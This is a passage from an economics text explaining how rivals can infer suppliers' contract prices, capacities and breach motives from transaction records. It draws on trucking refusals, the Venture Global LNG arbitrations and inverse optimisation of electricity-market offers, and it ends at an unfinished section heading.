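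Long busy spells were hard to analyze with Larson's method because doubling the number of queued customers multiplied the work by about 32. In a working-paper version, *Deducing Queue Statistics From Transactional Data* (1987), he expected the calculation to be feasible for up to 50 queued customers and probably for 100. Bertsimas and Servi (1990), in *Deducing Queueing From Transactional Data*, found a method that multiplies the work by only about 8 for each doubling. Their method also estimates each customer's wait and allows the arrival rate to change over time. A further version updates the estimated queue after every departure, so an observer with a live feed of start and finish times could follow a supplier's queue as it grows.

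Records contain no start or finish times for customers who see a long queue and go elsewhere. *Inferring Balking Behavior From Transactional Data* extends Larson's method to estimate how many customers a business loses this way. It suggests that businesses could use the method to measure their own lost sales, but the estimate would be at least as useful to a competitor, because those customers are still looking for a supplier.

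## Was a contract broken for a better offer or for lack of capacity?

Every upper limit in the earlier examples depended on why the supplier failed to deliver. Suppose a supplier fails to deliver in a week when the spot price is 126 and its buyers have ordered 46 units. If it sold the goods elsewhere for more money, its threshold is below 126, and with damages of 20 and no goodwill, its contract price is below 106. If it could not make enough, its capacity that week was below 46, and the failure puts no limit on its contract price. If a machine caught fire, or the buyer quarrelled with it over quality, neither limit holds.

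An observer who is unsure of the cause can't safely impose both limits, because a false limit may exclude the true number. The lower limits from deliveries don't carry this risk.

### Patterns that separate the causes

Breaches for a better offer should cluster in weeks when the spot price is high. However, a busy market both raises the spot price and fills suppliers' order books, so breaches caused by lack of capacity also tend to follow the price. The observer needs to compare weeks in which the supplier had similar total orders but faced different prices. For example, if the supplier broke a contract in 2 of 20 such weeks when the spot price was low and in 9 of 20 when it was high, better offers probably explain most of the difference. Comparing weeks with similar prices but different total orders tests for lack of capacity in the same way.

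The size of the failure helps too. A supplier with a contract price of 100 and damages of 20 gains 6 on every unit it diverts to a spot market paying 126, so it has a reason to divert the whole order. A supplier that is seven units short will usually deliver the rest. (This test is useless for a truckload or a tanker's cargo, which either arrives or doesn't.)

A factory fire stops deliveries to every buyer, while a quarrel stops them to only one. A better offer may also affect only one buyer, because the supplier will first break the contract with the lowest threshold. A supplier short of capacity may cut every order a little or let down the customer it would lose least by disappointing, as the Kenyan rose growers did. If a supplier can make 50 units, has orders for 57 and leaves only Buyer 2 short, Buyer 2's contract probably has the lowest sum of price, damages and goodwill. This ranks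 Buyer 2's contract below the others but doesn't give the price of any of them.

Sales to other customers during the breach are usually the strongest evidence of a better offer, since they show that the supplier had goods to sell. But the supplier may have promised those goods months earlier and taken on more orders than it could fill. The signing date of the other contract would help to distinguish the two explanations.

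### A five-week log

Here is a made-up log for a supplier with four buyers.

| Week | Spot price | Units ordered | Units delivered | Who went short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 44 | 44 | Nobody |
| 2 | 108 | 47 | 47 | Nobody |
| 3 | 126 | 46 | 34 | Buyer 1, which received nothing |
| 4 | 118 | 57 | 50 | All four buyers, by about an eighth each |
| 5 | 103 | 45 | 35 | Buyer 3, which received nothing |

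The observer can weigh the causes with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each cause's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that cause were true, then scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose it first treats the three causes as equally likely and assumes the following chances.

| Evidence in the week of a breach | Better offer | Lack of capacity | Accident or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
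| Spot price above 115 | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Orders above any earlier week's deliveries | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| One buyer receives nothing and the rest receive everything | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Every buyer receives part of its order | 5% | 60% | 10% |

In week 3 the spot price was high, orders were below the 47 units delivered a week earlier, and one buyer received nothing. The product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315 for a better offer, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 for lack of capacity and 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126 for an accident or dispute. Dividing each by their total, and doing the same for the other two breaches, gives these probabilities:

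| Week | Better offer | Lack of capacity | Accident or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| 4 | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 88% |

Now suppose the observer learns that the supplier made a spot sale in week 3. If the chance of such a sale is 90% after a better offer, 10% when the supplier lacks capacity and 30% after an accident or dispute, the probability that a better offer caused the breach rises from 71% to 88%.

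The breach in week 4 suggests a capacity of 50 units. The supplier still delivered some units that week when it could have resold them for 118, so Buyer 1's contract has a threshold of at least 118 and, if the diagnosis of week 3 is right, below 126. With damages of 20 and no goodwill, the contract price lies between 98 and 106. The supplier also delivered to Buyer 3 in week 4 when it could have resold at 118, so it would not have abandoned that buyer in week 5 to resell at 103 unless the terms had changed. Ruling out a better offer raises the probability of an accident or dispute to 98%, although a sudden jump in production cost would look much the same.

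The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the observer believes that this supplier rarely breaches for a better offer, and starts with 10% for that cause and 45% for each of the others, the probability that the week 3 breach was for a better offer is only 35%, or 62% once the observer learns of the spot sale. Multiplying the chances also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the cause. High prices and heavy orders tend to occur together, so a week with both is weaker evidence than the multiplication implies.

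### Why truckers refuse loads

American trucking has the best data on this question, although shippers' software logs the refusal but not the true reason for it. *Great Expectations* (Acocella, Caplice and Sheffi, 2024) distinguishes a "strategic default", in which a carrier sends an available truck to a better-paying customer, from an operational refusal, in which the carrier has no suitable truck.

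*Service Refusals in Supply Chains* (Scott and colleagues, 2017) used the transactions of one large national shipper and found that better offers and lack of capacity both contribute to refusals, while a good relationship discourages them. According to a summary in Acocella, Caplice and Sheffi's *Elephants or Goldfish?* (2021), carriers were more likely to refuse a shipper that offered them loads infrequently, and more likely to accept loads from one that offered large, steady volumes and brought them more revenue. Carriers can plan their trucks around steady volumes, so some acceptances that look like goodwill may reflect convenience.

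The same shipper's spot prices averaged about 62% above its contract rates. Acocella and colleagues cite another estimate of 23–35%, depending on the state of the market. Besides the difference in data, a likely reason for the gap is that a shipper usually buys on the spot market only after its contract carriers have refused, so many of its spot purchases are for awkward loads or in bad weeks. A rival who used one shipper's spot bills to estimate what a carrier could have earned elsewhere would probably overestimate the carrier's temptation to break its contract.

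Carriers further down the shipper's list provide another test. According to the same summary, the first-choice carrier typically takes about 72% of loads and the spot market about 6%, which leaves roughly 22% for the backups. So when the first choice didn't carry a load, another carrier on the list did nearly four times out of five. If the next carrier accepts at once, the first more likely refused for a reason of its own, such as having a truck in the wrong city. If the whole list refuses, the cause is more likely to be the market. The test is imperfect because backup carriers charge 9–12% more, and the first carrier might also have accepted at that higher rate.

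In the 2024 study, Acocella and colleagues found that brokers coped better with irregular demand than carriers that owned trucks or hired small independent operators. Brokers can draw on many small carriers, whereas a company with its own fleet can't add trucks quickly. Both types placed a similarly high value on long relationships. The study followed loads from major American shippers over five years, with hundreds of contracted suppliers.

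A broker's refusal should therefore be better evidence about price than a fleet owner's. A broker rarely runs out of trucks to hire, but it has to pay roughly the spot rate for them, so it loses money on a load when that rate exceeds its contract rate. The spot rate is both what the broker could earn elsewhere and roughly what it pays to deliver the load. A fleet owner might refuse only because its trucks were busy.

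In tight markets, where long relationships do less to prevent refusals, sudden surges in a shipper's demand also led to more refusals, but a history of variable demand did not. An observer could therefore look for lack of capacity by checking whether a refusal followed a burst of orders from the same shipper. But the carrier also has better offers in a tight market, and it may choose to refuse the extra loads first because the shipper never promised to send them.

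Shippers often suspect that carriers also refuse loads to punish customers who squeezed them when trucks were plentiful. *Elephants or Goldfish?* tested this on 1,933,299 loads that 71 shippers offered to 1,650 first-choice carriers between September 2015 and May 2019, as the market went from slack to tight and back to slack. Carriers seemed to respond only to a shipper's current behavior, not to its behavior in the previous market. A rival trying to explain a refusal can therefore mostly ignore old grudges and judge the carrier's goodwill from how the shipper is behaving now.

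The 2026 market also tests these findings. *Shippers with little choice* (Cassidy, 2026) reports that by July spot rates had risen 49% in a year and contract rates 22%. Those increases imply that spot rates went from about 36 cents a mile below contract rates to 11 cents above. Some shippers complained that carriers they had treated well were demanding higher rates and threatening to leave. Others said that carriers had kept increases small for customers who had not pushed for deep cuts. The second group's experience doesn't fit the idea that carriers forget, but a few comments are weak evidence against data from nearly two million loads.

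Many refusals in the summer of 2026 were probably due to shortage or cost rather than better offers. Harris and Nguyen's estimates suggest that a typical carrier's threshold for taking a better offer is about 47 cents above its contract rate. If that still holds, an average gap of 11 cents would not be enough to tempt most carriers away, though the gap on some routes must have been much larger. Cassidy also quotes an analyst at the freight payment firm Triumph who described a collapse in the number of available trucks and rising costs for equipment, insurance and labour. A rival who attributed every refusal to a better offer would underestimate the carriers' contract rates.

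### Venture Global's missing cargoes

In trucking, a single refusal involves perhaps a few hundred dollars, and nobody investigates the reason for it. The dispute over the American gas exporter Venture Global shows how hard it can be to tell whether a seller lacked capacity or had a better offer, even when the sums are enormous and three arbitrators hear witnesses for weeks.

Venture Global signed long-term contracts to supply liquefied natural gas from its Calcasieu Pass plant in Louisiana. Argus Media reports that the plant began exporting on 1 March 2022, less than a week after Russia invaded Ukraine and drove up gas prices in Europe. By September 2024, the plant had loaded more than 360 cargoes, according to S&P Global (2024), but its long-term customers received nothing under their contracts until 2025.

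Shell, BP, Edison and Galp were among the buyers that filed arbitration claims. They accused Venture Global of profiting by selling the gas at spot prices instead of delivering it at contract prices (EnergyNow, 2025). The company replied that the plant was not yet ready for commercial operation because a faulty electrical system had kept it from working properly.

The buyers' case looks strong on the tests above, because spot prices were high and the supplier was selling to others throughout. The plant also can't have been short of gas overall. If each of the 360 cargoes held 60,000 tonnes, a modest load for a modern tanker, the plant exported about 8.6 million tonnes a year, compared with a design capacity of 10 million.

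Spot sales are normally the best evidence of a better offer, but Venture Global's couldn't show on their own that the company had broken its promise. The contract allowed it to sell to others until the conditions for starting deliveries were met. *Shell NA LNG LLC v Venture Global Calcasieu Pass, LLC* (Cohen, 2026), the New York judgment on Shell's challenge, quotes those conditions. Venture Global had to complete and commission all the facilities, the plant had to be able to supply enough gas to meet every obligation, and the company had to notify the buyer. Shell had asked for a fixed start date in the negotiations and did not get one.

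Shell argued that deliveries should have started after 24 October 2022. Venture Global declared the plant operational on 15 April 2025. In August 2025 Shell's tribunal ruled unanimously for Venture Global, partly because an independent engineer testified that declaring the plant operational in October 2022 would have been premature. The tribunal found the engineer honest and credible. Shell then claimed that Venture Global's lawyers had misled the tribunal about written communications with the engineer. On 2 March 2026 Cohen called this "pure speculation" and confirmed the award. This effectively ended Shell's challenge, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Rejects Shell's Bid to Overturn Arbitration Award With Venture Global* (2026).

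Argus Media reports that after the Shell award, Venture Global's chief executive said the company would probably win the remaining cases because they involved the same facts and similar contracts. It lost the next case, against BP. *BP Wins Arbitration Case Against Venture Global Over LNG Cargoes* (Williams, 2025) reports that the tribunal found the company had failed to declare the plant operational in time and to act as a "reasonable and prudent operator". In January 2026 Repsol's tribunal found that Venture Global had acted as a reasonable and prudent operator, and the law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that the company won that case in its entirety. Galp won its case in October 2026. Another customer, which Venture Global did not name, had settled a year earlier, as Offshore Engineer's *BP Wins $1B Arbitration Case Against Venture Global Over LNG Shipments* reports.

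The two winners, BP and Galp, are still waiting for their money. BP is claiming more than $3.7 billion, according to LNG Prime's *BP seeks more than $3.7 billion in damages from Venture Global*. Marcellus Drilling News' *Tribunal Says Venture Global Stiffed Galp on Calcasieu Pass LNG* (2026) puts the limit on Galp's compensation at $170 million and expects a hearing on the amount in 2027 or 2028. Galp says its supply contract remains in force, according to Jornal de Negócios' *Indemnização à Galp por incumprimento no fornecimento de GNL* (2026).

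A rival who recorded only the verdicts would count two breaches and two kept contracts for the same plant over the same months. The verdicts depended on how each tribunal judged the evidence and the contract, so a rival trying to work out prices or capacities would learn more from the shipping records.

Galp's limit suggests how weak the incentive to hurry was. Galp had agreed to buy a million tonnes a year. If its deliveries should have begun on the date Shell claimed, it missed about 2.5 million tonnes, or roughly 130 million British thermal units multiplied by a million. Compensation of $170 million comes to about $1.30 per million units. Leaving goodwill aside, delay would have paid whenever the spot price exceeded the contract price by more than that. The replacement cargo that Pakistan needed in March 2022 cost nearly $12 more than the contract price. (The limit may not hold for everyone.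 Venture Global itself has said that BP's damages could exceed the one in its contract.)

None of this shows that the electrical fault was invented. A supplier can have a real fault and still be slow to fix it because the delay is profitable, so lack of capacity and a better offer can both explain the same breach.

### Power stations that fail at the right moment

Electricity producers have a further reason to report a fault. In many power markets, all producers receive the price bid for the most expensive plant needed, so shutting down one plant can raise the income from the others. Suppose a company sells 1,000 megawatt-hours at 50 each. If it reports a fault in a plant that produces 100 of them and the price rises to 60, it earns 900 × 60 = 54,000 instead of 50,000, and saves fuel.

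In *Strategic Capacity Withholding through Failures in the German-Austrian Electricity Market* (2017), Bergler, Heim and Hüschelrath divided recorded plant failures into those a company could plausibly have chosen and those it could not. Higher prices were associated with more lost capacity only in the first group. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk applied a similar test to Sweden in *Strategic Withholding through Production Failures* (2019). They reasoned that if failures were purely technical, a plant's decision to report one shouldn't depend on the price. They found that it partly did for the producers whose plants tend to set the price.

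The main difficulty is that a failure raises the price, so the two will move together even if every failure is genuine. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk dealt with this by using only price changes that had outside causes. Even then, plants may run harder when prices are high and so break down more often, and an owner may postpone a repair until it suits the company. The studies are evidence that money influences failures on average, but they don't show which failures were false.

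A rival in another trade could run the same test on the accidents a supplier reports. If the supplier's machines seem to break mainly when the spot price is high, and orders are no heavier than usual, some of the reported breakdowns are probably excuses for taking a better offer.

### The stated reason

Suppliers choose what reason to give for breaking a contract. Many contracts excuse a failure caused by events outside the supplier's control, so a supplier that took a better offer has a motive to report a broken machine. A fully booked supplier may also prefer to blame an accident, if it doesn't want rivals to know that it has no room for another job. A buyer that wants damages has a motive to claim that the supplier took a better offer, even when a machine really did break.

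Such a statement is weak evidence. In week 3 of the made-up log, the probability of a better offer was 88% once the spot sale was known. Suppose the supplier then blames a machine fault, and suppliers in its position say this 95% of the time when an accident or dispute is the true cause and 80% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a better offer falls only to 86%. An admission that it sold the goods for more money would almost settle the question, because a supplier has little reason to make that up.

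A stated reason for a breach is more credible when lying about it would be expensive or easy to detect. A repair invoice, an insurer's inspection or a month without sales to anyone is harder to fake than a database entry. In the Shell case, the independent engineer had written monthly reports at the time of the alleged breach, long before the hearing. Shell still suspected that Venture Global had influenced the reports, because Venture Global had hired the engineer and commented on the drafts.

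## Can rivals' offers be reconstructed from what each one sold and the market price?

In the trades described so far, an observer had to work out why a supplier delivered or didn't. Wholesale electricity avoids most of that guesswork because a central operator, not the supplier, decides which plants run. Each producer tells the operator the price at which it will run each plant, and the operator picks the cheapest set of offers that meets demand. The offers are secret at the time, but the market price is public, and in many places so is each plant's output.

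Inverse optimisation works back from the solution of an optimisation problem to the hidden numbers behind it. Liang and Dvorkin (2023), in *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets*, explain that American power markets suit the method because operators disclose most of their rules, publish the results accurately and rarely have to correct a price.

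Some operators eventually publish the offers too. According to *Your bids are showing* (Ravi, 2026), the Texas operator does so after 60 days, with the generators' names. PJM, which runs a large market in the eastern United States, waits four months and replaces the names with codes. A rival preparing tomorrow's offer therefore has good reason to estimate the others' offers from sales and prices instead of waiting for publication.

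### The operator's problem

Write *bᵢ* for the offer price of plant *i*, *qᵢ* for the quantity it produces, *Kᵢ* for its capacity and *D* for total demand. Ignoring the transmission lines for now, the operator chooses the quantities that minimise

*b*₁*q*₁ + *b*₂*q*₂ + *b*₃*q*₃ + …

while making sure that the quantities add up to *D* and that each *qᵢ* lies between 0 and *Kᵢ*. The market price *s* is the amount by which this total would rise if demand rose by one unit.

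When the operator has found the cheapest solution, every plant satisfies

*bᵢ* = *s* − *uᵢ* + *vᵢ*.

Here *uᵢ* ≥ 0 is what the operator would save if plant *i* had one more unit of capacity, and it is zero unless the plant is running at its limit. Similarly, *vᵢ* ≥ 0 is the extra cost of forcing plant *i* to produce one unit, and it is zero unless the plant is idle.

A plant that runs at partial capacity has *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* both equal to zero, so its offer equals the market price. The operator would have used more of it in place of a more expensive plant if it had offered less, and less of it if it had offered more. A plant running at its limit must have offered the market price or less, and an idle plant the market price or more.

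These conditions look like the supplier's choice between delivering and breaching, but without damages or goodwill, which don't matter to the operator. Unlike a yes-or-no flag, they can also give an exact number.

### Three plants

Suppose the observer knows the capacities of plants A, B and C and sees five hours of results. Plants not shown set the price in hours 2 to 5.

| Hour | Price | Plant A sells (of 300) | Plant B sells (of 200) | Plant C sells (of 150) |
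|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 300 | 120 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 72 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 300 | 200 | 150 |

In hour 1, A runs at its limit, so its offer is at most 50. B runs partway, so its offer is exactly 50. C is idle, so its offer is at least 50.

If the offers stay the same, hours 2 and 3 show that A's offer is between 28 and 35, and hours 4 and 5 show that C's is between 72 and 90. If A later sells 180 units at a price of 31, its offer is 31.

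B's owner now knows that C will not undercut B at any price below 72. If no other plant with spare capacity offers less than 72, B can raise its offer from 50 to 71 and still sell its 120 units in an hour like the first.

### Which offers come to light

In 2013, Ruiz, Conejo and Bertsimas turned this reasoning into a method for bidders, which Liang and Dvorkin build on. They imagined a producer that is large enough to move the price and sees each day how much every rival sold and the price at every point on the network in every period. The producer looks for the offers under which those quantities and prices satisfy the operator's conditions in all periods at once. When the operator's problem is linear, the inverse problem is linear too, so a computer can solve it quickly. Ruiz, Conejo and Bertsimas illustrated the method on a simple example and a realistic case.

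The method recovers only offers that set the price in at least one period. If a plant always runs at full capacity, the observer learns only that its offer is no higher than the lowest price seen, and if it never runs, only that its offer is no lower than the highest.

The 2013 method assumes that the observer knows everything about the market, including the transmission lines, except the offers. Liang and Dvorkin found that the observer doesn't need to know about the lines. When lines are full, prices differ from place to place, but a plant running between its minimum and maximum output has still offered exactly the price at its own location. The observer can therefore read the offers directly from the local prices and each plant's output and limits.

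One study tested this kind of reconstruction on a model of New York's power network with 1,814 nodes and 362 generators, built from public data. Real plants offer their output in steps, cheapest first, and each step behaves like a separate small plant. With ten steps per generator, there were 3,620 hidden prices to find. From 2,136 simulated hours covering February, April and August 2018, the method recovered 44% of the prices, with an average error of 0.88%. Four-fifths of the recovered prices were based on fewer than five hours of useful data. The method recovered nothing for 53 generators because they never set the market price.

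Liang and Dvorkin argue that such generators don't usually compete with the others, so a rival loses little by not knowing their offers. This is mostly right for a plant that always runs, but less convincing for an idle plant next in line, like C in the example, because its offer determines how far a rival can push up the price.

A real rival would also have to wait for the data, because New York's operator publishes local prices daily but other market results only every three months.

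### What the guarantees cover

If a plant's offer varies a little from hour to hour, each hour in which it runs at partial output gives a slightly different price. Liang and Dvorkin look for the single price that fits these best, using gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error.

They prove that the fit approaches the best possible one, with a shortfall that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps. Taking a hundred times as many steps cuts the upper bound on the shortfall to a tenth. They also prove that the best answer is unique if the error measure penalises large misses more than proportionally, as squared error does.

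These guarantees bound the distance between the computed price and the price that best fits the data, but the best-fitting price can itself be wrong. With squared errors, the best fit is the average of the hourly numbers, so gradient descent is unnecessary. The quality of the data determines how close that average is to the true offer.

Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, prove something about the data itself. They consider an observer who sees a series of decisions made under varying conditions and fits the hidden numbers behind them. If the decisions contain no noise, the chance that the fitted model rules out the next decision is at most about

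2(*d* + ln(1/*β*))/*T*,

where *d* is the number of unknowns, *T* is the number of decisions observed and *β* is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 10 unknowns, 1,000 decisions and a 5% risk, that is 2.6%. Twice as many decisions would halve it, which is the same rate at which yes-or-no delivery records narrowed the range for a contract price.

However, a model can predict decisions perfectly with the wrong numbers. If plant C never runs, an offer of 95 explains that as well as an offer of 300. Fatemi and colleagues give a similar example, in which an estimate fits every observation only because it treats a range of choices as equally good.

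### Hidden limits on transmission lines

Local prices can also help us infer the limits of the network. Suppose cheap plants in the west serve customers in the east through one line. While the line has room, the price is the same at both ends. When it is full, the operator has to run more expensive plants in the east, and the eastern price rises above the western one. If western plants produce 300 units in such an hour and western customers use 200, the line's limit must be the remaining 100.

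On a real network, power from any plant spreads over many lines. When a line is full, it causes a price gap at each location in proportion to the share of that location's power that flows over the line. If two locations have price gaps of 4 and 8 in one hour and 6 and 12 in another, the same line is probably full both times, and the second location sends twice as large a share of its power over that line as the first.

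Birge, Hortaçsu and Pavlin (2017) applied inverse optimisation to the Midcontinent market, which covers much of the central United States. They used its published outcomes to recover parameters of transmission limits that the operator does not reveal to participants. The prices they recalculated from the reconstructed market were highly correlated with the actual ones under a wide variety of conditions. However, they assumed that the data contained no noise. The recalculated prices could also be wrong despite the high correlation, since prices that were always 10% too high would be perfectly correlated with the actual ones.

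### With less information

*Generator Cost Coefficients Inference Attack via Exploitation of Locational Marginal Prices* (Wang and Srikantha, 2025) considers plants whose offer price rises linearly with output. The price and quantity sold in two different hours are then enough to find the line. If a plant sells 100 units at a price of 42 and 150 units at 47, its offer starts at 32 and rises by 0.10 per unit. At a price of 60, it should sell 280 units. If it sells only 200, its capacity is 200.

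They tested this on three standard simulated networks. On the 30-node network, they recovered the lines almost exactly and could also estimate the maximum output of four of the six generators. On the 14-node network, the typical error in the coefficient that sets the slope was about 0.02, which is large when the true value can be as low as 0.01.

Many operators publish only total output, not the output of individual plants. Wang and Srikantha found that an observer can still infer each plant's slope, the extra output it supplies when its price rises by 1, if local prices move differently. Suppose two plants' local prices both rise by 2 between one pair of hours, and their combined output rises by 30. Between another pair, the first plant's price rises by 3 and the second's by 2, and combined output rises by 40. The extra rise of 1 in the first plant's price added 10 units, so its slope is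 10. It supplied 20 of the first increase of 30, which leaves 10 for the second plant, whose slope is therefore 5.

In tests on the two smaller networks, this approach estimated slope coefficients with typical errors below 0.001. It recovers how steeply each offer rises but not where it starts. It also assumes that no plant or line is at its limit, which is unlikely to hold in a busy market.

An observer may also have quantities but no local prices, as in most European markets, where a single price covers a large zone. Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets*, used only demand and production schedules. They drew random costs for the 12 generators of a test network, simulated the operator's choices for a day, and repeated this about 262,000 times. They then trained a neural network to estimate the costs from the schedules.

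Given one day's schedule, the neural network narrowed each generator's cost per unit to a small part of the starting range of €10 to €50. It barely narrowed the range for start-up costs, because the schedule hardly depends on them once a plant is running. Ordinary inverse optimisation made larger errors on the same problem because it treated every chance breakdown as a deliberate choice by the operator and adjusted the costs to explain it. The network's ranges were slightly too narrow, and it had the advantage of being tested on data from the same simulation it was trained on.

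All the accuracy figures for offers and costs here come from simulations, where the researchers know the true values. Texas would allow a tougher test, because an observer could reconstruct the offers there and compare them with the real ones 60 days later.

### When the assumptions fail

An observer who misunderstands the operator's rule will misread its choices. A plant that offered 50 may run partway at a price of 80 because it can't increase its output any faster, and the observer will infer an offer of 80. A plant that stays on overnight at its lowest safe output may have offered more than the price. A fault may cut a plant's capacity from 300 to 250, so that the plant seems to be running partway when it is at its limit.

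Liang and Dvorkin measured this kind of damage by regenerating the New York results with a fuller version of the operator's rules, including limits on how fast plants can change their output, and analysing them with the simple version. The share of prices they could recover fell from 44% to 36%. The average error rose from 0.88% to 3.47%, or from 44 cents to about $1.70 on a $50 offer. A rival could still bid quite well with the larger error.

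A producer that doesn't know the network can try to learn how the market behaves from past results. In *A Data-Driven Pool Strategy for Price-Makers Under Imperfect Information*, Zheng, Guo and Chen (2022) trained a program to predict which plants and lines would be at their limits under given offers and demand. They relied on prices following a simple linear formula as long as the same plants and lines are at their limits. This method helps a producer choose its own offer but doesn't by itself show what each rival offered.

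Errors in the published prices seem to matter less if the observer uses the median rather than the average. On the 14-node network, Liang and Dvorkin added errors averaging $100 to 5% of the prices. The plant's true offer was $25.45. Averaging the hourly numbers gave $29.17, but minimising absolute errors, which amounts to taking the median, gave $25.56. The 5% error rate is a harsh test, since New York's operator corrects prices in fewer than 0.1% of intervals.

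The median doesn't help when the offer changes. Suppose a gas plant offers 40 in February and 52 in August, after gas has become more expensive. An observer who pools the two months might estimate the offer at 46, which the plant never offered. The limits from different months can also contradict each other, as they do for a supplier whose threshold changes.

The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) distinguishes classical models, which assume that the hidden numbers fit the data perfectly, from data-driven models, which allow for a poor fit. A data-driven model will always give an answer, even if the rivals changed their offers halfway through the data. It is safer to look first for hours that the same offers can't explain, and to split the record between them.

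### From offer to cost

A rival can learn from the offers what a plant did at past prices. To predict how the plant will respond when competition changes, the rival needs to know its cost. In a market with many small producers, offers would be nearly the same as costs, since a producer that offers above its cost risks standing idle when it could have made a profit. A large producer, however, can gain by offering above its cost.

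Suppose a producer sells *q* units at an offer of *b*, its last unit costs *c* to make, and its rivals would together sell *m* more units for every extra 1 on the price. If it raises the price by 1, it earns about *q* more on what it still sells. It also loses *m* sales, each of which was worth *b* − *c*. It stops raising its offer when the two balance, so

*c* = *b* − *q*/*m*.

If *b* is 50, *q* is 200 and *m* is 40, the cost is 45. If rivals respond more strongly, with *m* at 200, the same offer implies a cost of 49. The subtraction is like the one used to infer California road builders' costs from their bids, and it needs the same kind of theory about why the bidder made that offer.

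The observer can sometimes estimate *m*. Birge and colleagues used their reconstructed market to calculate how the demand facing a producer responds to price when some lines are full, which is essentially *m*. But *q* can be misleading if the producer has contracts the observer can't see. If the producer had already sold 160 of its 200 units at a fixed price, it would gain from a higher market price on only the other 40. Its markup would then be 1 instead of 5, and its cost 49.

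*Learning from Past Bids to Participate Strategically in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (Chen, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2018) builds a full method on this kind of balance. It assumes that every supplier chooses its offer to maximise its own profit given everyone else's offers, and that rivals already know how steeply each plant's costs rise with output. It splits the remaining cost into a fixed part and a part proportional to the public price of fuel. For example, if a gas plant's remaining cost is 30 when gas is at 3 and 44 when gas is at 5, that cost is 7 times the gas price plus a fixed 9. A rival can then update its estimate whenever the gas price moves, which is one of the main reasons offers change.

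Several sets of costs can fit the same history, so Chen and colleagues search among them for one that also predicts new data well. They drop suppliers that never set the price. In their simulations, bidding on the estimated costs led to much the same offers as bidding on the true ones. But the method starts from past offers, so if a rival has had to infer those offers, any mistakes carry over into its cost estimates.

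Risanger, Fleten and Gabriel are more pessimistic in *Inverse Equilibrium Analysis of Oligopolistic Electricity Markets* (2020). They fitted models of large competing producers and concluded that the estimates are generally inconsistent, meaning that more data need not bring them closer to the truth. They recommend conventional statistical methods for making the estimates. Their objection matters because a model of strategic bidding can fit a history of offers closely and still overstate how much of each offer reflects market power rather than cost.

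More recent work assumes less sophisticated bidders. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) assumes that participants form their beliefs about others from a rolling window of recent reports, and looks for the private valuations that would make their reports sensible given those beliefs. The observer still has to guess the length of that window. If firms coordinate, as Ravi notes some in Alberta appear to have done, any model of independent bidding would wrongly count part of their joint markup as cost.

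Pirlet and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that offers scatter randomly around cost. If a plant always offers 5 above its cost, their method would most likely overestimate its cost by 5.

### Why ordinary contracts reveal less

In an earlier version of their paper, Birge, Hortaçsu and Pavlin say their method requires the market to allocate goods optimally and each local price to result from that optimisation. A power market with a central operator comes close to this, but a trade in which buyers and suppliers contract privately usually doesn't.

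Suppose a supplier with a capacity of 200 units sells 120 at a contract price of 50. In the power market, the unsold 80 would show that its offer was exactly 50. In a contract trade, the supplier might have been willing to sell at 40 but found no other buyer, so the sale shows only that its offer was at most 50. Being idle would also put a limit on a supplier's offer in the power market, but not in contract trade, where an idle supplier may have been willing to sell at 45 to a buyer that never asked.

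Even a buyer that compares offers may not choose the cheapest. The freight brokerage, for example, also scores carriers on quality. An observer who assumed that the cheapest bid always won would overestimate the loser's bid.

Contracts complicate the inference in electricity markets too, because producers sell some of their power outside the central auction. *An empirical estimate of the electricity supply curve from market outcomes* (2025) criticises studies that treat bids in the day-ahead auction as if they described the whole market's supply. A plant that has already sold its output elsewhere may look idle or expensive in the auction data alone.

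A sealed-bid auction for a single contract is the nearest equivalent outside electricity. If the lowest bid must win and the buyer announces only the winning price, the winner's bid is known exactly and every losing bid must have been at least that high. The market price puts the same kind of lower limit on an idle power plant's offer.

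## How much more do linked records reveal?

An observer learns less about a supplier from a single private contract than from a power market. But most suppliers have several contracts running at once, so the observer can make up some of the difference by linking records, which means establishing that they concern the same supplier and using them together.

Suppose the supplier in the earlier example charges three buyers the same price, with damages of 20 and no goodwill. For each buyer, the observer has seen one delivery and one breach for a better offer.

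| Buyer | Spot price at the delivery | Spot price at the breach | Range for the contract price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 127 | 92 to 107 |
| 2 | 117 | 132 | 97 to 112 |
| 3 | 108 | 123 | 88 to 103 |

Each range is 15 wide, but only prices from 97 to 103 lie in all three. Buyer 2's record sets the lower limit and Buyer 3's sets the upper one, so Buyer 1's record doesn't narrow the range any further.

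The gain depends on deliveries falling due at different times. If all three buyers had expected goods on the same two days, the supplier would have faced the same spot prices for all of them, and the observer would have found the same range from each buyer's records.

Linking records can also help separate goodwill from price, which completion flags can't do. Suppose Buyer 2 is closing down and the supplier expects no other customer to hear of a breach, so it has no future sales to protect. The supplier's delivery to Buyer 2 at 117 then shows that the price is at least 97. If all the buyers have the same price, that limit applies to the others too. Goodwill doesn't affect the upper limits, so the range of 97 to 103 would hold even if the supplier valued Buyers 1 and 3 very highly.

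Quantities in linked records can be added together rather than intersected. Suppose that in week 4 of the five-week log, the four buyers ordered 17, 16, 14 and 10 units and received 15, 14, 12 and 9. Each buyer knows only that its own delivery was one or two units short. The first can conclude that the supplier's capacity was at least 15, which is true but nearly useless. An observer with all four records can add the deliveries to get 50 and, because every buyer was short at once, infer that this was probably the supplier's exact capacity.

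Without the last buyer's record, the deliveries add up to only 41, and an observer who doesn't know that a record is missing will conclude that the capacity is 41.

### When buyers pay different prices

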